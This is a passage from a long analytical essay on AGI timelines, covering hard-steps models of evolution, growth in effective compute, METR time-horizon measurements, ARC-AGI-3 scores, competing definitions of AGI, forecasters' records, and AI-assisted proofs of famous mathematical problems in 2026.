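The scenario requires nervous systems to be common. If they were very improbable, the need for a good design would just make an existing hard step harder, and the usual timetable would still apply. Some biologists think that comb jellies, soft sea animals, evolved neurons separately from other animals, which would suggest that neurons are fairly easy to evolve. But comb jellies have no brains, so they aren't evidence on whether most designs scale.

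Engineers could reach a similar dead end if an early success attracted all the money and talent, which is roughly LeCun's complaint about language models. But unlike evolution, engineers can abandon a successful design and start again.

### A calculation that intelligent life is rare

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler et al. (2021) tried to estimate how improbable four major evolutionary transitions were: the origin of life, complex cells (those with a nucleus, like ours), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence with language.

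The main calculation assumes that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain habitable for another billion years. It dates life to 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells to 1.8 billion, sex to 1.2 billion and intelligence to roughly the present.

They assumed almost nothing about the average wait for each transition. They allowed anything from about five minutes, which is less time than bacteria take to divide, to 10^19 years, and gave every order of magnitude in that range the same probability. If they had given every year the same probability instead, 90 per cent of the probability would have gone to waits of more than 10^18 years.

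Next they calculated how likely Earth's dates would be for each set of average waits. They divided this by the chance that all the transitions would finish in time, because only planets where they do have anyone to study the dates. As in Carter's model, the dates can rule out very short waits, but can't distinguish an average wait of a trillion years from one of a quadrillion.

The table shows the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 per cent chance of completing the listed transitions in time.

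| Transitions included | Before using the dates | After using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life and complex cells | 42% | 4.1% |
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, complex cells and intelligence | 27% | 0.2% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% |

Some of the paper's more extreme figures can't be right. For life and intelligence alone, it gives a 32 per cent probability that the chance of success is below one in 10^24. But if neither average wait exceeds 10^19 years, the chance of completing both can't fall below about one in 10^19. The paper's probabilities fit thresholds of one in 10^6 and one in 10^12 much better than the printed thresholds of one in 10^12 and one in 10^24, so the printed thresholds appear to be mistakes. This doesn't affect the figures in the table above.

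The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Even without any dates, the four-transition model gives an 82 per cent probability that the chance of success is 1 per cent or less. With three transitions, the calculation would give even odds that the chance exceeds 1 per cent only if the upper limit on each average wait were as low as about 16 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think nobody knows enough to set such a low limit. They compare an improbable transition to a random search for a protein's correct shape. A chain of 300 units has more than 10^285 possible shapes, so such a search would be hopeless. Modern proteins fold in seconds because evolution has selected chains that fold reliably, but no such selection existed before life began.

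This is a good reason to take very long waits seriously, but it isn't evidence that any particular transition took one. For language, the paper mentions that several mutations, each useless alone, might have had to occur together by chance. It also mentions the opposing view that natural selection improved language gradually, as it did the eye.

Evidence that a transition happened twice independently would change the result greatly. Multicellular life, for example, has evolved more than 40 times, so it cannot be astronomically improbable. Evidence that a transition happened earlier would usually change it much less. Even finding complex cells from 3 billion years ago would not rule out an average wait of more than a trillion years for them to evolve. Adopting the Self-Indication Assumption, which favours theories with many observers, would also overturn the conclusion.

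According to a letter in the journal Inference, the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver objected that Earth's transitions need not happen elsewhere, and that life on other planets might take a different route to intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that if much easier routes existed, most observers would have evolved by one, so we should expect to find one in our own past.

### A history without hard steps

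Mills and colleagues proposed in *Science Advances* in February 2025 that there may have been no hard steps. They examined five popular candidates: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They grant that these look like hard steps, since each seems to have happened only once and they are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, but they offer other explanations for why a step might seem unique.

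An evolutionary step that seems to have happened only once may have happened other times in lineages that died out without leaving a trace. More than a billion years ago, a complex cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium, and its descendants include over 500,000 species of land plants. An amoeba called *Paulinella* also took in a photosynthetic bacterium, but only about 100 million years ago, and biologists know of just three photosynthetic species in its group. If these had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

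A successful lineage can also stop others from repeating its invention, by filling the niche or changing the environment. Photosynthesis, for instance, filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life began. This resembles the dead-end scenario but leads to the opposite conclusion. If the first lineage blocks the others, a step that happened only once may still have been easy, whereas a step that looks quick may have succeeded only because a lucky design came first. We can't tell which is true from the fossil record or the number of surviving lineages.

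Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans mainly to the slow rise of oxygen. People can't live permanently in air with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and open fires need nearly 88 per cent. The atmosphere did not reliably reach such levels until 420 to 400 million years ago, so humans could not have existed for about the first 91 per cent of Earth's history. This is a strong reply to Carter, who treated Earth's environment as unchanging while life evolved.

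This explanation is less helpful for the evolution of brains, because humans still took another 400 million years to appear. It also works only if oxygen tends to rise on planets like Earth. If oxygen rarely does, the improbable step is geological rather than biological. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version in which the last two transitions had to wait for oxygen and then for land vertebrates. This made fast transitions more plausible, but slow ones still had most of the probability.

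Watson defends the hard-step model but accepts that the environment caused long delays. He estimates that about 1.5 billion years passed while photosynthesis and complex cells reshaped the planet, during which the next hard step was impossible. With a habitable period T, n hard steps and a total delay D, the average time at which the last step happens is

(nT + D) / (n + 1)

If T is 5.7 billion years and humans appeared after 80 per cent of it, the original model fits best with four hard steps. With the delay of 1.5 billion years, it fits best with between two and three. Watson's favoured candidates for the hard steps are photosynthesis, complex cells and humans.

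But Watson assumes that humans were a hard step and doesn't infer it from the dates. Suppose instead that complex cells were the last hard step and everything after them took a fixed 1.8 billion years. To leave time for humans, complex cells had to evolve within a window of 3.9 billion years, and they appeared about 2.8 billion years into it. If there were no other delays, that timing also fits two or three hard steps, all of them long before the first brain.

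*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), a paper on why we see no aliens, cites the criticism by Mills and colleagues to defend a simple model with fewer assumptions. Other researchers still expect a few very hard steps but disagree about which ones.

### What astronomers and biologists could look for

The two sides make opposite predictions about planets around other stars. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If there are no hard steps at all, signs of technology should be common on such planets too. Watson expects that simple life might be common, but that astronomers will almost certainly find no planet where life has made the atmosphere rich in oxygen. He warns that oxygen alone would not prove a planet has life, because it can build up without life. Oxygen together with methane would be much better evidence,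 since the two gases react and something must keep replacing them.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model predicts that something makes planets around red dwarfs bad places for complex life. These small stars can last a trillion years. If their planets were as habitable as Earth, the extra time would make life there at least 10,000 times as likely to complete the transitions, yet we do not orbit a red dwarf. The model also predicts that biologists will not find easy routes to the first living things or the first complex cells.

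Mills and colleagues want biologists to search on Earth for lost cases of evolutionary steps thought to have happened only once, and to work out what conditions each step needed and when those conditions first appeared. Further comparisons between birds, mammals and octopuses would tell us more about how hard brains were to evolve than an exoplanet's atmosphere would, since an atmosphere can't reveal whether anything on the planet thinks.

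### Which steps an engineer must repeat

A step can be astronomically improbable and still not matter to a programmer.

| Step | Evidence about its difficulty | Does an AI engineer face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Life and the genetic code | One known origin, still unexplained | No |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | One known origin | No |
| Complex cells | One surviving lineage | No |
| Neurons and the basic plan of brains | Could hide a lucky design | Partly, though engineers can study the result |
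| Brains of clever animals | Evolved several times | Yes |
| Human language and culture | Only one living species, with room for about one recent hard step | Yes, but human writing supplies much of the result |

Even if Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right that intelligent life is rare, AI may be no harder to build. In their calculation, the origins of life and of complex cells could explain the rarity by themselves, because these two steps leave only a 4.1 per cent probability that the chance of success is above 1 per cent.

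Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the hardest steps were the genetic code and symbolic language, because each needed a code and something to interpret it at the same time. DNA carries the instructions for the molecules that read it, so neither is much use alone. Similarly, words are useless without listeners who share the rules for understanding them, and people pass on many of those rules through language itself. They use game theory to argue that populations can approach such a system but easily slip away from it, since small errors or cheating can undo the progress. Engineers do not face the obstacle of evolving a genetic code, but they might face the one posed by symbolic language.

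This is a conjecture about why the two steps were difficult. The paper does not measure how improbable either was. Even if language was extremely hard to evolve, AI developers avoid much of the difficulty by training on human writing.

If evolution got lucky in a way that could still affect AI, the luck most plausibly came in the early design of brains. Artificial neural networks already handle images and language with units far simpler than real neurons, so those abilities don't seem to need any hidden feature of biological neurons. But brains learn from much less experience than language models do, and nobody knows whether that efficiency depends on a design that evolution found only once.

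## Evidence on whether more computation brings more general ability

Between 2020 and 2026, AI developers increased the computation used in their largest training runs several thousandfold. If computation is the main obstacle to AGI, those years should have brought large gains in general ability without any fundamentally new idea. The test is imperfect because algorithms also improved, but Cotra's 2020 model provides predictions to compare with the results.

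### How fast effective compute grew

In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander concludes that most of Cotra's assumptions held up but that one badly wrong number spoiled her forecast. Her figures, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of her model, implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

Alexander took this comparison from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. Crox used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, together with projections of what AI companies plan to do next, so the higher figure is partly a forecast.

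| | Cotra and Davidson's assumption | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in physical computation | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time for a trillionfold increase | 22 years | 12 years |

The 3.6 in both columns is a coincidence. On a logarithmic scale, faster algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the two forecasts. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which neither Cotra nor Davidson had allowed for.

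The number of years effective compute takes to rise a trillionfold is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of its yearly growth factor. That is 11.7 years at the faster rate (12/1.03) and 21.6 years at the slower one (12/0.556). Counting from 2020, the increase would be complete by about 2032 at the faster rate, instead of about 2042. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

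Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of nearly 70 per cent a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system nobody has built. But later research suggested that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

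She had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, though he worried more about the guess that chips would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, later objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now consider most likely.

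The retrospective shows that Cotra's method would have predicted the supply of effective compute well if she had started with better numbers. It can't test the other half of her model, her estimate of how much compute AGI needs, because nobody will know whether that was right until somebody builds AGI.

### Why better algorithms are not the same as a bigger computer

Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, or about 1.5 millionfold in six years. That is just over six of the twelve orders of magnitude in Kokotajlo's thought experiment. However, all twelve are increases in physical computation, whereas developers' physical computation grew about 2,200-fold and better methods supplied the remaining factor of about 700.

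The claim that a new method is worth 700 times more computation relies on an estimate of how well the old method would have done with 700 times more, because nobody has trained a model the old way on that scale. If the old method would have levelled off below the new one's performance, no amount of computation would have closed the gap. The gains also apply only to particular kinds of system. A better way of training language models would not help Crystal Nights, the project that evolves animals in a simulated world, because it would not reduce the number of operations needed to simulate the animals.

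People who think AGI needs new ideas can point out that nearly half the growth since 2020, on a logarithmic scale, came from ideas. Their opponents can answer that these were mostly small improvements, which researchers found by running many experiments, and that experiments take computation. Alexander sides with the opponents and thinks the new kind of algorithm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared so far. The nearest candidate is letting models reason at length before answering, which developers began doing in 2024.

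### Longer tasks

The best-known measure of the ability developers gained from this effective compute comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than a person.

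| Model | Date of the estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About one working week |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes and Chan, 2025) gives the first figure, 50 minutes, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the last, a 40-hour week. An increase of that size in 20 months means one doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal also reports.

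Horizons are much shorter if the agent has to be reliable. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5's horizon at 80 per cent success was only 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its horizon at 50 per cent. METR finds that the two horizons grow at very similar rates. If the ratio between them has stayed the same, GPT-6 Astra's 80 per cent horizon is about seven hours. Even 80 per cent is low for many purposes, since an agent with that success rate will complete five tasks in a row only about a third of the time.

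The horizons are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The growth rate is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent.

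Multiplying task length by ten adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the progress before 2025 look less impressive, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easier range, so the effect does not explain the growth since then.

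That growth is close to tenfold a year, nearly the same as the growth in effective compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the trend, leans towards the view that the match is a coincidence, rather than a sign that each tenfold increase in effective compute makes horizons ten times longer. It puts growth in horizons before 2024 at only about threefold a year. Alexander finds no change in compute growth in 2024 that would explain why horizons began to grow faster. The more likely cause is the arrival of models that reason before answering, which developers train on problems a computer can check. These models use more computation while they work, but someone first had to find a way to make the extra computation useful.

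Models have also become better at problems they must solve without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon on such problems at roughly 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. The same researchers had predicted that these horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Longer written reasoning therefore does not fully explain recent progress.

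The results also bear on Cotra's biggest uncertainty, how much experience a model needs before it is clear whether a change has helped. Alexander argues that her neural-network anchor requiring the least computation is now ruled out, because models can do tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. But the length of a task is different from the length of the feedback in training. Today's models learn mostly by predicting the next word and by solving problems that a computer can check quickly, yet they can do work that takes a person days. If models can learn long tasks from short feedback, AGI may need less computation than her longer-horizon anchors suggest.

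It is less clear whether this progress extends to other kinds of work. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in several measures of ability and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easy. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

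### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's puzzle tests, comes closer to measuring general ability because practice on familiar tasks should help less. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. The organisers tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game.

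ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores under two setups. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so the model can keep using them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
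| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores were 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. Since the model and the games are the same in both columns, the gap comes from what the model can remember. Astra can work out the rules of nearly every game, but often fails when it has to rely on its own notes. With the adapter, the model's reasoning effort hardly affects its score.

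Each setup is fair for a different purpose. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. The adapter gives a better comparison with people, who do not forget their reasoning after every move.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. Astra also invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules, much like the explicit symbols that Marcus has long said neural networks lack.

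This is strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models can't learn an unfamiliar rule from little experience, but weaker evidence that more computation gave them this ability. OpenAI called Astra the product of its largest training run, but a new model usually combines a larger run with new methods, and the scores can't separate their effects. The games are also much tidier than the real world, because the same action always has the same effect and every game has a definite goal.

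### Has AGI arrived?

When Astra came out in September 2026, Brockman said that OpenAI had reached AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. The society, which runs a research conference on AGI, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed and concluded that no test is generally accepted.

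Astra's scores on some tests are far from mastery. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The society also warned against crediting one system with the achievements of several. OpenAI's most striking mathematical result of that month came from a stronger internal model, and Astra only helped to check it.

Marcus replied to Huang by pointing to a test he had devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It has ten very different tasks, and the two men would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality. ARC Prize called Astra a major advance but declined to call it AGI.

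Much of this dispute disappears once people say which definition they mean.

| Definition of AGI | Do the systems of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| General in scope, at any level of ability (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, and so did those of 2023 |
| Can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Yes in small games, but unproven elsewhere |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy (OpenAI's charter) | Probably not yet |
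| Does nearly all the cognitive work people can do | No |
| Does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for under $25 an hour (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | No |

OpenAI's definition is the hardest to judge, because "most" work could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of what employers pay for. One small test suggests that the systems still fall short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two were the highest-ranked models on its index of AI ability. The tasks are cognitive work that people do every day, so the result is direct evidence that the models don't meet the stricter definition, though a research institute's work is unusual and models might do better at more routine jobs.

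### How forecasters have done

Forecasts of AGI have moved much earlier since Cotra's model, which centred on the 2050s. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own forecast to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and later dates come mostly from people who expect today's methods to fail.

She has since underestimated progress again. In January 2026 her median forecast for the longest 50 per cent time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her predictions already looked much too conservative. The horizon reported in November was a working week, which is about the 40 hours she had given a one-in-five chance of being exceeded.

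One prominent forecast erred in the other direction. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which in 2025 published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later revised the figure to about 75 per cent.

The group's dates have moved earlier during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace all of a company's human researchers and outperform the best of them,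 would exist before 2029.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues interpret this as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, there had been less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by then. When they kept only the simulated histories that matched this acceleration, the median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027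 to mid-2028.

This is a lot to infer from one rough estimate about one company. METR said it would not be surprised by any acceleration from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If the acceleration were 1.3-fold and the same share of it were due to AI, the AI-driven speed-up would be only about 1.2-fold. Much of the report is also redacted, so outsiders can't check the evidence behind it. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

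If they are right, the argument over computation and ideas will soon matter less, because a company with enough chips could run thousands of AI researchers to look for the missing ideas. Those AI researchers would need good judgement about what to work on, which is where METR's tests found AI weakest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" in September and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The intern can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still choose research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

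### Reliability, robots and lasting learning

Sceptics' best evidence comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at checking on training runs, but failed three quarters of the time at complex programming for the systems that run finished models. On METR's tidier tasks, the best agents succeed about half the time at work that would take a person a week.

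The difference is even larger when the standard is 80 per cent success. In Naam's (2026) comparison, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the horizons estimated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as the horizon observed inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google for the same models. Naam's figures imply that agents reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

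These short horizons probably make agents look weaker than they are. An agent that manages nearly half of three-hour tasks, yet needs tasks as short as 12 minutes to reach 80 per cent, must be failing for many reasons unrelated to length. Some requests may be vague, or impossible for anyone. If a quarter of requests at every length were impossible, a perfect agent would never reach 80 per cent. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less data, is well ahead. But real jobs include vague requests too, and a good employee asks what the customer wants or explains why the request can't be met.

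These results provide little evidence about robots, because METR's tasks, the ARC games and OpenAI's research all take place on a computer. The AGI Society also noted that nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence. Some older tests require a body, such as the coffee test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. LeCun can therefore accept every score in this section and still maintain that language models lack an understanding of the physical world. The scores are evidence against his argument only to the extent that it also implied that language models would fail to work out the rules of a new environment on a screen.

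The evidence on lasting learning is similarly incomplete. METR designs its tasks so that someone with no background knowledge of the project can do them, and says a two-hour task is best understood as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. A long time horizon therefore shows that an agent can do a lot on its first day, but not that it would be any better after six months. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on remembering what happened earlier in the same game. The adapter helps it do that but does not store the skill in the model for later use.

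## Evidence on what AI achieves without full generality

If the systems of 2026 are not yet AGI, we can use the present to check past forecasts about the world before AGI and to see which kinds of work changed first.

### What became of the 2020 list

Kokotajlo's 2020 list contains more than thirty developments that might come before advanced AGI. He called it a speculative brainstorm and spent little time judging how likely each item was. The table shows what became of several of them.

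| Possible development | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Powerful theorem provers | AI has proved some of the most famous open conjectures |
| AI that understands language well, and software that completes code | In wide use, and agents now write whole programs |
| A rush of investment in AGI | The largest training runs use several thousand times as much computation as in 2020 |
| Tools that speed up research | Very powerful in mathematics, uneven in laboratory science |
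| Detailed scans of whole human brains | Researchers have mapped about a cubic millimetre |
| Nanofactories | Nobody has built one |
| An event that convinces a significant minority that AGI is near | Some people think the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is one |

Kokotajlo didn't expect every item to be dramatic. He listed theorem provers mainly because they might help with AI safety research that involves proofs.

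He and Asya Bergal also made a button that generated a random future from the reader's probability for each item. He warned that it ignored correlations between the items, and those correlations turned out to matter a great deal. Language models supplied the theorem provers, the coding software and many of the research tools within a few years of each other. Brain scanners and nanofactories, which need new instruments or materials, have advanced much more slowly.

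### AI as services, and the order of changes

Drexler made a more systematic forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected developers to build a growing range of AI services rather than a single mind with its own goals, because people want particular jobs done, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and each job has a budget and a deadline. Some services would help to build others, and eventually there would be services for nearly every task, including learning new tasks. Together, they would have the abilities people expect of AGI, even if no single system among them was a general agent.

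Drexler was right that people would mostly give AI limited jobs, and that AI would do some of the work of building AI. He was less right about specialisation, because companies now sell access to a few general models, and the same model can translate a document, repair a program and search a DNA database.

If the abilities arrive at different times, their order could be important. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that early changes affect who has power, how people think about AI and what tools they have when later changes come. The research organisation compares three possible paths:

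- **Silent intelligence explosion:** AI changes little until a breakthrough quickly leads to superintelligence. This is close to what Byrnes expects.
- **Turbocharged economy:** AI agents speed up growth and research in many industries, and put many people out of work, before an intelligence explosion begins.
- **Epistemics first:** AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, so they may understand their situation better by the time more powerful systems arrive.

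Forethought thinks people pay too much attention to the silent path. Technologies rarely advance in large jumps, so systems short of AGI should be able to have large effects, and current ones already seem close to having them. It also thinks people could change the order of developments, for example by investing early in tools for coordination.

The events of 2026 don't fit any of these paths neatly. Pure mathematics changed more abruptly than almost any other field, yet Forethought doesn't list it among the early effects. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős in May. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each, and in October it released hundreds of results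 at once. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, though the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted one might come in 2050.

### Two famous problems

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from a simple and well-understood set. If it is true, the number of primes up to any size stays very close to a known formula.

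Claude had already tried to prove it and failed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the attempt had produced a new related result, which two of the company's mathematicians then examined. On 20 November, one of them, Levent Alpöge, announced a proof of the original problem that he and Claude had found together.

In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had combined two ideas in a simplified "toy" problem and guided the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

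One of Claude's contributions concerned a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on an easier version of the hypothesis. The method relies on functions with several zeros at the same point, such as x³, which has three at x = 0. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Claude proposed imitating the effect with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain would have about √X links for a weighted count of the primes up to X.

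Marcus says this took months, while VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says it took about six weeks. The dated steps in Alpöge's announcement run from 6 October to 16 November, but he had been doing mathematics with Claude for months before that.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. By the next day, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had checked all 175,187 files and found no errors, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Luke Sernau and collaborators have since produced a version with about 76,000 lines.

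3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, is that every method of solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, so adding some fixed number of variables always at least doubles the work.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. Trying every combination of values takes 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. In the new method, the exponent grows more slowly than n. If it grew like √n, for example, it would only double when the number of variables quadrupled. The method also counts the solutions, which is a harder problem. But the theorem describes what happens as n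 becomes very large, so it doesn't imply that the method is fast on problems of ordinary size.

The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 reports in *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) that, according to Anthropic's paper, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human intervention. OpenAI announced its own AI's refutation at almost the same time, so the result did not depend on one lucky run at one company. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

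| | Riemann hypothesis | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Proved | Refuted |
| Who found the main ideas | Alpöge and Claude | An internal Claude model |
| What they had to find | An argument that covers every zero | One fast enough algorithm, and a proof of its speed |
| What Anthropic's side released | Lean code with no readable proof | A paper and a Lean proof |

The length of the Riemann proof can't be the whole reason it involved so much human guidance when the other problem involved none. In August, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people first proved in the 1990s, in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Claude could therefore complete a very long proof when it had a known argument to build on.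 It could also find a new route to a result that researchers soon simplified. Alpöge's guidance may have mattered most because the Riemann proof was both long and new, and someone had to decide which of many possible directions to pursue.

This is a guess based on three cases. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computation, but thinks it was surely some of both.

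### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours (about 20,000 agent-hours in total) and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

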